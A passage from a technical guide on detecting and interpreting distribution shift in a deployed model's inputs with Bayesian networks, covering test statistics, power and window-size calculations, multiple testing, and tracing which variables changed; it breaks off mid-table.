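Here p and p′ are the training and operational probabilities for a row, and the sums run over all rows of all tables. For weather, the limits are 0.020 and 0.0625, and the true divergence, 0.0282, lies between them. The weighted squared error is therefore a reasonable guide to the divergence unless some training probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

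None of these distances has a natural threshold, because the value expected by chance depends on the sample sizes and the number of table entries. Maia Polo and colleagues criticise an earlier framework for measuring several kinds of shift by a distance without a formal test, which left its false alarms uncontrolled. An operator can set a threshold using the random splits of held-out data described earlier, with one part of each split the size of a window. The threshold is the distance that only 5% of the comparisons exceed. The distance then serves as a test statistic, and permutation can supply its p-value.

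Researchers have also designed tests that don't require a known graph. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) compares two networks of two-valued variables in which no variable has more than d parents. Its algorithm runs two tests on every group of d + 1 variables, one based on the Hellinger distance and one on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the values are. Nine variables with up to three parents each form 126 groups of four. Because the groups include variables with no arrow between them, such a test could detect that rain has started to fall mostly at night.

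### Scoring new data under the training model alone

The software can also look for a shift without estimating an operational model. It gives each new input x a score of −log P_train(x), which is high when the input is improbable under the training model. Each input gets a score immediately, whereas estimating new tables takes a whole window.

However, the average score equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the entropy of the operational distribution, so a fall in entropy can mask the divergence. If P(wet) fell from 0.20 to 0.10, the average score for weather would fall from 0.50 to 0.36, and the new images would look more typical than the training images even though their distribution had changed.

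Cowell, Dawid and Spiegelhalter (1993), in *Sequential model criticism in probabilistic expert systems*, argued that anyone who specifies a network in advance should monitor how well it predicts real cases as they accumulate. Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021), in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*, give the formula for one such check, called a node monitor:

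Z = Σ (score − expected score) / √(Σ variance of the score)

The sums run over the observations so far. The expected score and its variance come from the network's probabilities, so a score either lower or higher than expected can indicate a poor fit. If the network is right and there are enough observations, Z has a standard normal distribution, and a value beyond ±1.96 suggests a poor fit. A parent-child monitor applies the same formula to the observations in one row of a table.

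With the training probability fixed at 0.20, a window with 300 wet images in 1,000 gives Z = 7.9. Z² is 62.5, higher than Pearson's statistic of 55.0, because the monitor treats the training probability as exact. The resulting error is small when the training set is ten times the size of the window. If the two were the same size, the monitor would raise false alarms about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

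Equally filled intervals cause a more serious problem. If a feature without parents has five such intervals, each has a training probability of 0.20, so every input scores log 5, even if all the new values fall in a single interval. Comparing two tables would easily detect this shift.

The current software was not designed to detect shift. Leonelli and colleagues describe sequential monitors that predict each observation from the earlier ones in the same dataset. They applied these monitors to 392 medical records and found that predictions of diabetes became suspect after about the 300th record. Using parent-child monitors, they traced the poor fit to patients with low glucose and a high body mass index. *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* (2019) notes that parent-child monitors were historically used to check the effects of learning and of the chosen priors.

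R-universe's *Package 'bnmonitor'* lists both sequential monitors and final ones, which assess the fit to a full dataset. According to the documentation for *seq node monitor*, the sequential function takes a graph and one table of data, but not probabilities from an earlier model. An operator who supplied only the window would be checking the window against itself, because the function would estimate the new rate of 0.30 from the first few hundred images and then report no problem.

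Placing the training data before the window in the same table works better, but the 10,000 unremarkable training images dilute the result, so Z would reach only about 2.2 by the end of the window instead of 7.9. Applying the formula directly to the window, with the training tables held fixed, is better for detecting shift.

### Choosing a statistic

| Statistic | Distribution when nothing has changed | Strength | Weakness |
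|---|---|---|---|
| G or Pearson's chi-squared | Chi-squared, with one degree of freedom per free probability | Fast, and splits exactly by variable and row | Unreliable when counts are small |
| G with permutation | Calculated by shuffling dataset labels | Valid for small counts and for graphs with missing arrows | Slower, and needs the original training data |
| Bayes factor | Not needed | Can support "no change" | Depends on the prior |
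| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Needs calibration | Measures size, and splits exactly by variable and row | Infinite if a value is new |
| Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon or squared error | Needs calibration | Measures size, and always finite | Harder to trace to a variable, or sensitive to how rows are weighted |
| Node monitor with fixed training tables | Standard normal | Gives a result after every input | Misses changes that leave the average score the same |

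## How much operational data is needed

Suppose the share of wet images rises from 0.20 in 10,000 training images to 0.30 in use. The test on the weather table has one degree of freedom, so Pearson's chi-squared must exceed 3.84 to raise an alarm at the 5% level. Whether it exceeds that threshold depends heavily on the window size.

| Images in the window | Chi-squared if exactly 30% are wet | p-value | Chance of an alarm |
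|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.078 | 43% |
| 100 | 6.2 | 0.013 | 70% |
| 200 | 12.2 | 0.0005 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 55.0 | about 10⁻¹³ | over 99.9% |

The last column allows for chance variation in the window. With 50 images, at least 16 must be wet to trigger an alarm, so a real change of this size goes unnoticed more than half the time.

### The power formula

When the distribution has changed, G and Pearson's statistic approximately follow a non-central chi-squared distribution. This is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables, one per degree of freedom, after the mean of one of them has moved from 0 to √λ. Its average is the degrees of freedom plus λ, so λ measures the strength of the signal. For a moderate change,

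λ ≈ 2hD, where h = nN/(n + N)

Here n is the number of images in the window, N is the number in the training data, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the operational distribution from the training one. The power is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the alarm threshold. With one degree of freedom, 80% power at the 5% level requires a λ of 7.85.

For the rise from 0.20 to 0.30, D is 0.0282, so h must be about 139 and the window must contain about 140 images. Halving the change roughly quadruples the number of images needed.

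| New share of wet images | Images needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 140 |
| 0.25 | 560 |
| 0.22 | 4,700 |
| 0.21 | No window is large enough |

The last row follows from the formula for h, because h is always smaller than both n and N. Detecting a rise to 0.21 requires an h of about 12,700, which is impossible with 10,000 training images. The training estimate of 0.20 is itself too uncertain to detect so small a rise.

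For a given window, though, a larger training set soon stops helping much. With 1,000 images in the window, h is 500 for 1,000 training images, 909 for 10,000 and 990 for 100,000, so the last tenfold increase strengthens the signal by only 9%. *Two-Sample Test for Sparse High Dimensional Multinomial Distributions* (Plunkett and Park, 2017) proposes a test for large tables that has the same limit. The noise in its statistic depends on p₁/n₁ + p₂/n₂ for each table entry, and the smaller sample dominates that sum.

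Detecting a change in a rare row takes a larger window. Suppose the probability of low contrast on wet nights falls from 0.60 to 0.40. This is a large change, but only 6% of images are from wet nights, so D is 0.0049. Testing that row alone takes a window of about 880 images, about 53 of them from wet nights.

### How degrees of freedom hide a change

A chi-squared variable with many degrees of freedom fluctuates more, so a test on the whole network needs a larger λ, about 3.5 times the square root of the degrees of freedom for large networks. The next table gives an example in which only the weather table changes, from 0.20 to 0.30, and the operator tests the sum of G over all tables.

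| Degrees of freedom | λ needed for 80% power | Images needed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weather alone) | 7.85 | 140 |
| 6 (driving network) | 13.6 | 250 |
| 3,012 | 199 | 5,400 |
| 54,027 | 823 | No window is large enough |

In the network with 3,012 degrees of freedom, a window of 1,000 images raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 16%.

Testing each table separately avoids most of this loss. With nine tables, a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by nine, and the test on weather then needs about 240 images. Theory supports testing separately when few probabilities change. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) shows that the chi-squared test can be powerless when only a small fraction of many counts change, while a test based on the single most extreme count still works if the fraction is small enough. The paper also shows that higher criticism, a method that checks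 whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce, does well whether the changes are few or many. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2021) reach similar conclusions in *Sparse Uniformity Testing* for a single distribution over many values.

The whole-network test is better than separate tests at detecting small changes spread over many tables. Suppose six later tables have 500 degrees of freedom each, and each changes enough to contribute a λ of 40. The whole-network test, with 3,012 degrees of freedom, then raises an alarm 91% of the time, while separate tests with the Bonferroni correction raise one about half the time. An operator can run both kinds of test and divide the 5% false-alarm rate between them.

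The Bonferroni correction can be stricter than necessary when tests overlap. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) gives the example of a two-class model whose detector tests the predicted probability of each class. The two probabilities add up to 1, so both tests always give the same result, and halving the threshold unnecessarily halves the false-alarm rate.

### When the tables are too sparse

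These calculations assume that the table entries have reasonably large counts. If a feature and its three parents have ten intervals each, the feature's table has 1,000 rows and 10,000 entries, so a window of 10,000 images averages one image per entry.

The chi-squared approximation fails badly when the counts in the table are very small. For example, a reference set of 20,000 images and a window of 10,000 might both be spread evenly over a table with 9,000 degrees of freedom, with no change between them. The 5% threshold is then about 9,220, but the G statistic averages about 10,900 because its terms for very small counts are larger than they would be under the approximation. Almost every window would raise a false alarm. Pearson's statistic averages about 8,800 because empty entries contribute nothing, so it would almost never raise a false alarm but would also miss some real changes.

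A designer can remove a parent to reduce the number of rows. Two parents give 100 rows, with an average of ten images per entry. Merging each parent's intervals into three instead, as described earlier, gives about 37 images per entry. However, merging can hide changes that cancel out. If two rows are equally common and the probability of low contrast rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in one but falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in the other, the probability in the merged row stays at 0.40.

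Another remedy is to test only well-filled rows. A common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five per entry, or at least 50 window images for a row with ten entries. Real features are usually uneven, so some rows may have enough images even when the average row does not. If 60 of the 1,000 rows held 60% of the images, each would have about 100 images in the window. Testing only those rows would cut the degrees of freedom from 9,000 to 540 and the required λ from about 340 to under 90. The operator should choose the rows by their total counts, before looking at how the probabilities differ, and can merge the remaining rows into one.

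Permutation corrects the false-alarm rate without changing the table, but it does not add information, and a poor statistic remains poor. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, explain that both the chi-squared and likelihood-ratio tests can have low power in large sparse tables. Part of the trouble is that Pearson's statistic divides by the expected count, so a few very rare values can dominate it. Their alternative for comparing a sample with a known distribution is

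T = Σⱼ [(Xⱼ − npⱼ)² − Xⱼ] / max(pⱼ, 1/d)

where Xⱼ is the count for entry j, pⱼ its known probability and d the number of entries. Subtracting Xⱼ removes the part of the squared difference expected from chance, and the lower limit on the divisor stops rare entries from dominating. The software sets the threshold by simulating from the known distribution, since neither a normal nor a chi-squared approximation is reliable here.

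Plunkett and Park's test applies a similar idea to two samples. It adds up the squared differences between the two sets of proportions, subtracts the amount expected by chance, and divides by an estimate of the noise only at the end. The result can follow a normal distribution even when most entries have counts of 0, 1 or 2.

Such tests can work with little data because detecting a change is easier than estimating it. According to Balakrishnan and Wasserman, for a table with d entries, the sample needed to test fit grows with √d, while the sample needed to estimate the whole distribution grows with d. If the table has 10,000 entries, √d is 100.

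### What theorems guarantee

Computer scientists have proved similar results for Bayesian networks. They usually measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Their tests must be correct at least two-thirds of the time, whether the distributions are equal or at least ε apart.

The strongest result for a known graph comes from Canonne and colleagues. For v two-valued variables with at most d parents each, their test needs a number of samples proportional to

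2^(d/2) × √v / ε²

and no test can do better by more than a constant factor. Here ε is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. The result requires at least one of the two networks to be balanced: no table entry may be too close to 0 or 1, and no parent configuration may be too rare. In the version for a known training model, the test raises an alarm if any parent configuration occurs much more or less often than expected. Otherwise it uses a fixed number of samples from each row, so that the results for different rows are independent.

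The power formula gives the same growth rate. By Pinsker's inequality, 2D is at least ε², so λ is at least about hε². The test needs a λ of about 3.5 times the square root of the degrees of freedom. The network has at most 2^d × v degrees of freedom, so this square root is at most 2^(d/2) × √v.

Daskalakis and Pan drop the balance requirement and allow K values per variable. Their test compares the joint distribution of each variable and its parents in the two datasets. If the whole networks differ by a total variation distance of ε, at least one of these local distributions must differ between the datasets by a squared Hellinger distance of at least ε²/(2v). Because the test looks for such a small local difference, the required sample size grows with v instead of √v, but the test also indicates which local distribution changed.

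The test in *Entropy Equivalence Testing* also does not require the two networks to have the same arrows. The next table compares the formulas for nine two-valued variables with at most three parents each and a total variation distance of 0.1. The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Test | Assumptions | Growth of the required sample | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
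| Canonne and colleagues | Same known graph, at least one network balanced | 2^(d/2) × √v / ε², with ε twice the total variation distance | 212 |
| Daskalakis and Pan | Same graph | K^(3(d+1)/4) × v / ε² | 7,200 |
| *Entropy Equivalence Testing* | At most d parents, graphs may differ | min{2^(3d/4) × v / ε², 2^(2d/3) × v^(4/3) / ε^(8/3)} + v² / ε⁴ | 814,000 |

Freezing the structure therefore reduces the amount of data needed, as well as making the tables comparable. The amount needed also depends on how many values each feature can take. With ten intervals per feature instead of two values, the result of the formula from Daskalakis and Pan rises from 7,200 to 900,000.

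The theorems are useful for predicting how the requirement grows when a designer adds variables, parents or intervals, but these values are not recommended window sizes. For the simplest case, with no arrows and a known training model, Canonne and colleagues' proof uses a constant of 2,716, which gives about 204,000 samples for nine variables and a total variation distance of 0.1. The power formula for G gives about 390 for the same problem. The proof covers every possible case, and Canonne and colleagues did not try to keep its constant small, whereas the power formula relies on the chi-squared approximation.

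### Setting a minimum size of change

With very large windows, by contrast, the test flags changes too small to matter. With a million images on each side, shares of 0.200 and 0.202 give a chi-squared of 12.5 and a p-value of 0.0004. Yet if light is still independent of weather, this change raises the failure rate of the pedestrian detector described earlier only from 3.08% to 3.09%.

The operator can avoid such alarms by changing the null hypothesis from "no change" to "no change larger than a tolerance". Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, build such a tolerance into a test for rising error rates, and Dolin and colleagues use one to test for drops in the performance of medical models. A tolerance works equally well in a test for changes in an input's distribution.

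Suppose the operator will accept a rise of up to 0.02 in the share of wet images. The test subtracts 0.02 from the observed rise, divides by the standard error, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 1.645. With 10,000 training images and a window of 1,000, a share of 0.30 gives 5.3, well above the threshold. A share of 0.24 gives 1.4, too low for an alarm, although the ordinary test would give a p-value of 0.003. The test can't raise an alarm in the million-image example, because the observed rise is smaller than the tolerance.

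Adding a tolerance also increases the data needed. If the true share is 0.24, the ordinary test needs about 900 images for 80% power, but the test with a tolerance of 0.02 needs about 3,700.

Testing a whole network takes much more data. *Testing Product Distributions* (2020) gives a test that distinguishes a Hellinger distance of at most ε/2 from one greater than ε. Its sample size is proportional to K^(d+1) × v / ε², times a logarithmic factor, which is about the number of samples needed to learn the tables. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) shows that the sample size grows at nearly the same rate for estimating the total variation distance between two networks. With nine features (v), five intervals (K) and three parents (d), K^(d+1) × v is 5,625. Detecting a distance of 0.1 would take over 560,000 images, before including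 constants and logarithmic factors.

It is usually more practical to set tolerances for individual variables or rows. To summarize a whole table, the operator can estimate the divergence as

(G − degrees of freedom) / (2h)

which removes the average effect of chance when the counts are large. For the rise from 0.20 to 0.30 with 1,000 images, this gives 0.027. For the million-image example it gives 0.00001.

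### Testing repeatedly over time

An operator who tests one window a week at the 5% level should expect between two and three false alarms a year, with a 93% probability of at least one. Dividing the 5% by 52 lowers that probability to about 5%, but the window needed to detect a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 grows from 140 images to about 310.

If monitoring has no planned end, the thresholds can get stricter over time. For example, the threshold for the t-th test could be 0.0304/t². These thresholds add up to 0.05 however long monitoring continues. But by the 52nd week the threshold is about 0.00001, so later changes are hard to detect.

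Checking the same window repeatedly as it fills also raises the false-alarm rate. Ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. This is lower than the 40% expected from ten independent tests because the checks share data, so a Bonferroni correction would be stricter than necessary.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a sequential test instead, which an operator can check after every input. It works as follows:

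1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average error in the original data.
2. After each new labelled input, calculate a lower confidence bound on the average error in use. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, which has a stated probability of being correct at every time simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chosen level. The test needs outcomes because it tracks errors, but the same method works for any quantity with fixed limits. An operator could replace the error with an indicator that is 1 for a wet image and 0 for a dry one. This would monitor one table entry without labels, but a full network would need many such monitors and a correction for multiple testing.

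A longer window can make a brief shift harder to detect. Suppose the share of wet images is 0.30 for 200 images and 0.20 for the rest. A window that covers exactly those 200 images raises an alarm 91% of the time. In a window of 1,000 images that includes them, the average share is 0.22, and the chance of an alarm falls to 32%. An operator who wants to detect both brief, large shifts and slow, small ones can test windows of two lengths and divide the allowed false-alarm rate between them.

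### Dependent observations

All these figures assume independent images, which neighbouring video frames are not. If each scene has b frames and the correlation between frames from the same scene is ρ, the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 frames come from scenes of ten frames each, a correlation of 0.5 between frames within each scene reduces the effective sample size to 182, and a correlation of 1 reduces it to 100. If the operator ignores this correlation and compares the 1,000 frames with 10,000 independent training images, a nominal 5% test raises false alarms about 38% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second.

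Taking one frame per scene is enough for properties that vary from scene to scene, but weather lasts much longer. If every day is either wet or dry throughout, a month of driving provides only 30 observations of weather, even if it contains millions of frames. The standard deviation of the share of wet days is then 0.073, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 is well within ordinary variation.

The training data have the same limit. If the 10,000 training images come from 100 days, N is only 100 for weather. Since h is always less than N, it can't reach the 139 needed to detect this rise with 80% power, no matter how long the window is. A training set can therefore be too small to monitor weather even if it is large enough to monitor contrast.

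Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test allows the distribution to drift during use, but it still requires independent observations. The operator therefore has to sample less often or treat each scene or day as a single observation.

### Choosing the window by simulation

The power formula gives a starting point, but it can be wrong for sparse tables. Simulating from the training model gives a better answer, as follows:

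1. **Choose the changes worth detecting.** Write each one as an altered copy of the training model. One copy might raise P(wet) from 0.20 to 0.25, and another might lower the probability of low contrast on wet nights from 0.60 to 0.40.
2. **Pick a trial window size.** The formula gives 560 images for the first change and 880 for the second, when each is tested alone. Because the operator will test several tables, 1,000 is a reasonable start.
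3. **Simulate no change.** Draw a reference dataset and a window from the training model, using their planned sizes. For each simulated image, draw the variables without parents first, then each child from the row that matches its parents. Estimate both sets of tables, calculate the test statistic, and repeat 10,000 times. The value that 5% of the results exceed is the alarm threshold. For several tests, use the corrected percentage for each.
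4. **Simulate each change.** Draw the reference dataset from the training model and the window from the altered copy. The share of results above the threshold is the power. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate near 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.
5. **Adjust the window.** Increase or reduce its size until every chosen change reaches the required power, such as 80%.
6. **Check the threshold on real data.** Real images may not satisfy the graph's independences, so repeat the random splits of held-out data described earlier, keeping scenes or days whole, and count the false alarms.

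For the last step, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt compared 100 random splits of the original data and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the resulting p-values. They note that this also helps with samples of 10 to 100, where a test can produce only a few distinct p-values. But 100 splits give only a rough threshold. If the splits were independent, an estimated false-alarm rate of 5% would have a standard error of about two percentage points with 100 splits and 0.7 with 1,000. For a small dataset, the true uncertainty is larger because the splits overlap so much.

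The resulting window size is measured in independent observations, so the operator must convert it into time separately for each variable. If a fleet records 200 independent scenes a day, 1,000 observations of contrast take five days. If the whole fleet drives in the same weather and each day counts as one observation, detecting a rise in P(wet) from 0.20 to 0.30 takes at least 140 days. The operator could shorten this by collecting data from regions with independent weather, or by monitoring only for larger changes.

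## Interpreting an alarm: which variables changed, what kind of change it is and whether it matters

An alarm means P(X) has probably changed. The test statistic is a sum over variables, so the operator can look at each variable's share to see which tables differ, then work out what caused the difference and whether it affects the predictive model.

### Locating the change

In the worked example with 1,000 new images, the share of wet images rose from 0.20 to 0.30, and everything else varied only by chance or as a result of that rise. Because wet images have low contrast more often, the share of low-contrast images also rose, from 0.164 in the 10,000 training images to 0.187 in the new ones. A test on contrast alone responds to this second rise, but a comparison of the contrast tables does not.

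The following p-values come from Pearson's test, for that window and for one three times as large with the same proportions.

| What the test compares | p-value, 1,000 images | p-value, 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Light | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Contrast alone | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Contrast, given weather and light | 0.75 | 0.32 |

With 3,000 images, testing each variable alone flags both weather and contrast, and an engineer might waste time looking for a fault in the camera. Comparing the tables flags only weather.

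### Correcting for the number of tests

If nothing has changed, three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each p-value to 0.017. Weather easily meets this threshold in both windows, and no other variable in its network does.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the tests with the k smallest p-values. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the flagged tests at or below 5%.

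The looped rain sensor example illustrates the difference. Suppose the window has 700 images and the operator tests weather, light and each row of the contrast table. The window counts below are expected counts, rounded to whole images.

| Test | Training | Window | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast, wet night | 360 / 600 | 15 / 42 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Low contrast, wet day | 280 / 1,400 | 8 / 98 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
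| Low contrast, dry day | 280 / 5,600 | 31 / 392 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Low contrast, dry night | 720 / 2,400 | 60 / 168 | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Wet weather | 2,000 / 10,000 | 140 / 700 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| Night | 3,000 / 10,000 | 210 / 700 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's threshold is 0.008 for every test, so it flags only the two wet rows. Benjamini-Hochberg also flags the row for dry days. Both miss the row for dry nights, which has changed too, so a row can change without being flagged. Testing the contrast table as a whole gives a p-value of 0.000025, which suggests testing whole tables first and looking at rows only in the tables that differ.

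Bonferroni is safer for deciding whether to raise an alarm, while Benjamini-Hochberg is better for listing things to investigate, where one false lead in twenty does little harm. Repeating the tests every week requires a further correction, as described earlier.

### When a changed table identifies the cause

With the looped sensor, the contrast table changes even though the broken part is the rain sensor, because the arrow from recorded weather to contrast is not causal. Real rain lowers contrast and also triggers the sensor, but the sensor's reading has no effect on the camera. In training, the reading tracked rain closely, so the arrow was useful for describing the data. Once the readings stopped following the rain, they no longer predicted contrast.

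A changed table identifies a cause only if the arrows run from causes to effects and the network includes every common cause of two or more of its variables. Each table must also describe a separate physical mechanism that can change without affecting the others, which *Causal Discovery from Changes* (2013) calls modularity. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) separates intrinsic shifts, which are changes in a mechanism itself, from the shifts that remain visible when some variables are hidden or only some cases reach the dataset. The looped sensor causes a visible shift in the contrast variable, although the mechanism that produces contrast has not changed. If the designer added an accurate weather report from another source as a parent of both the sensor reading and contrast, only the table for the sensor reading would change.

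A reversed arrow also makes it harder to tell which mechanism changed. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that if one variable causes another and either mechanism changes, both tables change in a network with the arrow reversed, barring exact cancellations. Suppose only P(wet) changes, rising from 0.20 to 0.40, and the network's arrow wrongly runs from contrast to weather. Every number in the network then rises: P(low contrast) from 0.164 to 0.203, P(wet | low contrast) from 0.39 to 0.63 and P(wet | high contrast) from 0.16 to 0.34.

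Perry and colleagues use this to learn which way the arrows point. They score each possible graph by how many of its tables change between pairs of environments, and prove that no graph scores lower than the true one. An operator with records of several past shifts could use the same idea to check a graph. If almost every shift changed most of the tables, the graph probably has a wrong arrow or is missing a common cause.

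### Dividing a change among its causes

When several mechanisms change at once, the operator may want to know how much each contributed to an outcome such as the overall rate of low contrast. Suppose P(wet) rises from 0.20 to 0.40, and dirt on the lens raises the probability of low contrast on dry days from 0.05 to 0.10. The overall rate rises from 0.164 to 0.224. The contribution assigned to each change depends on which table the software replaces first. Weather accounts for 0.039 of the rise and the lens for 0.021 if the software starts with the weather table, but weather accounts for 0.032 and the lens for 0.028 if it starts with the contrast table.

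Budhathoki and colleagues remove this dependence on order with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each contribution over all possible orders. Here the contributions are 0.0355 for weather and 0.0245 for the lens. A contribution can be negative if one change partly offsets another. The time needed for exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so large networks need an approximation.

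Budhathoki and colleagues applied the method to 30,718 American census records from 1994, comparing men with women instead of one period with another. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. The difference in the share earning over $50,000 came mainly from the table for occupation given education, while the tables for education and income contributed almost nothing. They used an algorithm to find the connections and domain knowledge to choose their directions, so the conclusion depends on those choices being right. They say that the effect of a wrong graph needs further research, and *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) also describes the method as starting from a correctly assumed graph.

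Sometimes the cause of a shift is in the software, which a network of input variables leaves out. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a causal graph that also covers the data pipeline, the model and the business decisions based on its predictions. For example, recorded customer activity might fall because the company has more customers from a less active age group, or because an error in reading the logs has dropped some events. The map has variables for both age group and log quality, so an engineer can trace the fall to one or the other. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments.

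### Locating shifted inputs without a network

Kulinski and colleagues assume no causal relationships between sensors. They test the distribution of each sensor's readings given those of all the others, and after an alarm they pick the sensor with the largest change. They simulated 25 sensors, where an attack might make one sensor replay old readings. When the other sensors carried a fair amount of information about the affected one, their best method detected the attack and named the right sensor 96% of the time, while tests on each sensor alone almost never did. When the other sensors carried a twentieth as much information, the best method's success rate fell to 13%.

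Picking the sensor with the largest change suits replayed readings when the change is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The change in one sensor given the rest then equals the divergence for all the sensors minus the divergence for the rest. If only one sensor replays old readings, the joint distribution of the others has not changed, so the amount subtracted for that sensor is zero and no other sensor can have a larger change. Ties are possible, however. With the looped rain sensor, weather and contrast both have a divergence of 0.0213, compared with 0.0035 for light, so we cannot tell from these three variables whether the fault is in the rain sensor or the contrast measurement.

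Testing each variable conditional on all the others can also flag several variables when only one has changed. Suppose dirt on the lens raises the probability of low contrast in dry daytime images from 0.05 to 0.15. Only the contrast table changes, but among low-contrast daytime images, the share that are wet falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and among dry low-contrast images, the share taken at night falls from 0.72 to 0.46. With enough data, the tests would therefore flag weather and light as well as contrast. For this kind of reason, Budhathoki and colleagues object that such tests do not explain why a distribution changed.

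In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 1,350 datasets with simulated faults. Given two new datasets, the network estimates the probability that each variable is faulty, without retraining. Its mean F-1 score was 0.894, where 1 would mean finding every shifted variable without a false positive. It was about 36 times faster on average than DataFix, an earlier method with similar accuracy. Methods that compare one variable at a time failed entirely when only the correlations had changed.

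Barrabés and colleagues define the shifted variables as the smallest set whose removal makes the two distributions match. This definition suits corrupted columns of data better than natural changes. If it rains more often, for example, contrast changes with the weather, so removing weather alone still leaves a mismatch. The definition therefore requires flagging both variables, as does testing each variable on its own.

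Natural changes also make faults harder to find. Kulinski and colleagues tried their test on real household energy records in the original time order, and it raised an alarm every time, with or without a simulated attack. After they allowed for ordinary drift, it detected only 9% of the attacks.

### Distinguishing kinds of shift

If true outcomes are available, the operator can add the outcome Y to both networks, with the inputs as its parents. The combination of changed tables then indicates the kind of shift.

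| Input tables | Outcome table | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Covariate shift |
| Same | Changed | Concept drift |
| Changed | Changed | Label shift, several changes at once, or a missing input |

This works only if the network includes the inputs that matter. Suppose Y is whether a pedestrian is in the road, with a probability of 0.10 by day and 0.02 at night in any weather. If Y has weather as its only parent, P(pedestrian | wet) is 0.076 in training, when 30% of wet images are taken at night. If that share later rises to 75%, this probability falls to 0.04. The outcome table then appears to show concept drift, although the probabilities of a pedestrian by day and at night haven't changed. Adding light as a parent of Y corrects this. Wide intervals can cause the same error, because inputs can shift within them.

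Reversing the arrows to run from the outcome to the inputs helps to identify label shift. Maia Polo and colleagues use the fact that the divergence of inputs and outcomes together splits in two ways:

D(X, Y) = D(X) + D(Y | X) = D(Y) + D(X | Y)

For example, suppose the share of patients with flu rises from 5% to 20%, while fever still occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of the others. The total divergence is 0.140. In the split with D(X), 0.050 comes from the rate of fever and 0.090 from the probability of flu given fever, so both seem to have changed. In the split with D(Y), all 0.140 comes from the rate of flu and none from its symptoms, which is the simpler explanation. Maia Polo and colleagues test all five divergences. Their test of P(Y | X) controls false alarms only approximately, because it relies on an estimate of that distribution.

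Without outcomes, the operator cannot detect concept drift. Even a change in the recorded inputs can be ambiguous, because it may come from the population or from how the software records the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If customers listen less, recorded activity falls and cancellations rise. If the software instead fails to match some customers to their listening records and fills in zeros, recorded activity falls in the same way but cancellations stay the same. The cancellation rate among customers with zero recorded activity then drops, which looks like concept drift even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

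### Why tables of hidden features change

A network built from hidden features needs a different interpretation because its arrows follow the calculations of a trained neural network. If the weights stay the same, the same input always produces the same activations, so the relation between one layer and the next cannot change.

The tables can still change, because they record only intervals of a few features. Let h₁ be the intervals of the parent features in one layer, and h₂ the interval of a feature in the next chosen layer. One table entry is

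P(h₂ = b | h₁ = u) = Σₓ P(x | h₁ = u) × 1[h₂(x) = b]

where the sum runs over possible inputs x, and the last factor is 1 if x puts the later feature in interval b and 0 otherwise. The trained network fixes that factor. If the entry changes, P(x | h₁ = u) must have changed, which means that different inputs now fall within the same combination of parent intervals.

For example, suppose one parent interval contains dark images, of which 60% show night scenes and 40% show tunnels. A later feature is high for 90% of the night scenes and 20% of the tunnels, so the table entry is 0.62. If the car then drives through fewer tunnels, and tunnels fall to 10% of the dark images, the entry rises to 0.83 although the neural network has not changed. A changed table for a deep layer therefore means that the new inputs differ in a way that the later feature responds to and the parent intervals do not capture,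 not that the layer has a fault.

This argument fails if someone has updated the weights or changed the numerical precision, or if the network contains a layer that recalculates its averages from each batch. The operator can check by storing a few hundred reference images with their activations and running the images through the deployed network again. If the new activations match the stored ones apart from rounding, the cause lies in the inputs. It could still be a fault in any resizing or colour correction done before the images reach the network.

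### Harmless and harmful shifts

Let e(x) be the predictive model's error rate on inputs x. Under covariate shift, e(x) stays the same, so the overall error rate changes by

Σₓ [P_use(x) − P_train(x)] × e(x)

The harm from a shift depends on whether inputs move towards values where the model makes more errors. The pedestrian detector described earlier fails on 20% of wet nights and 2% of other images, so its overall failure rate is 3.08%.

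| Change | Divergence | New failure rate |
|---|---|---|
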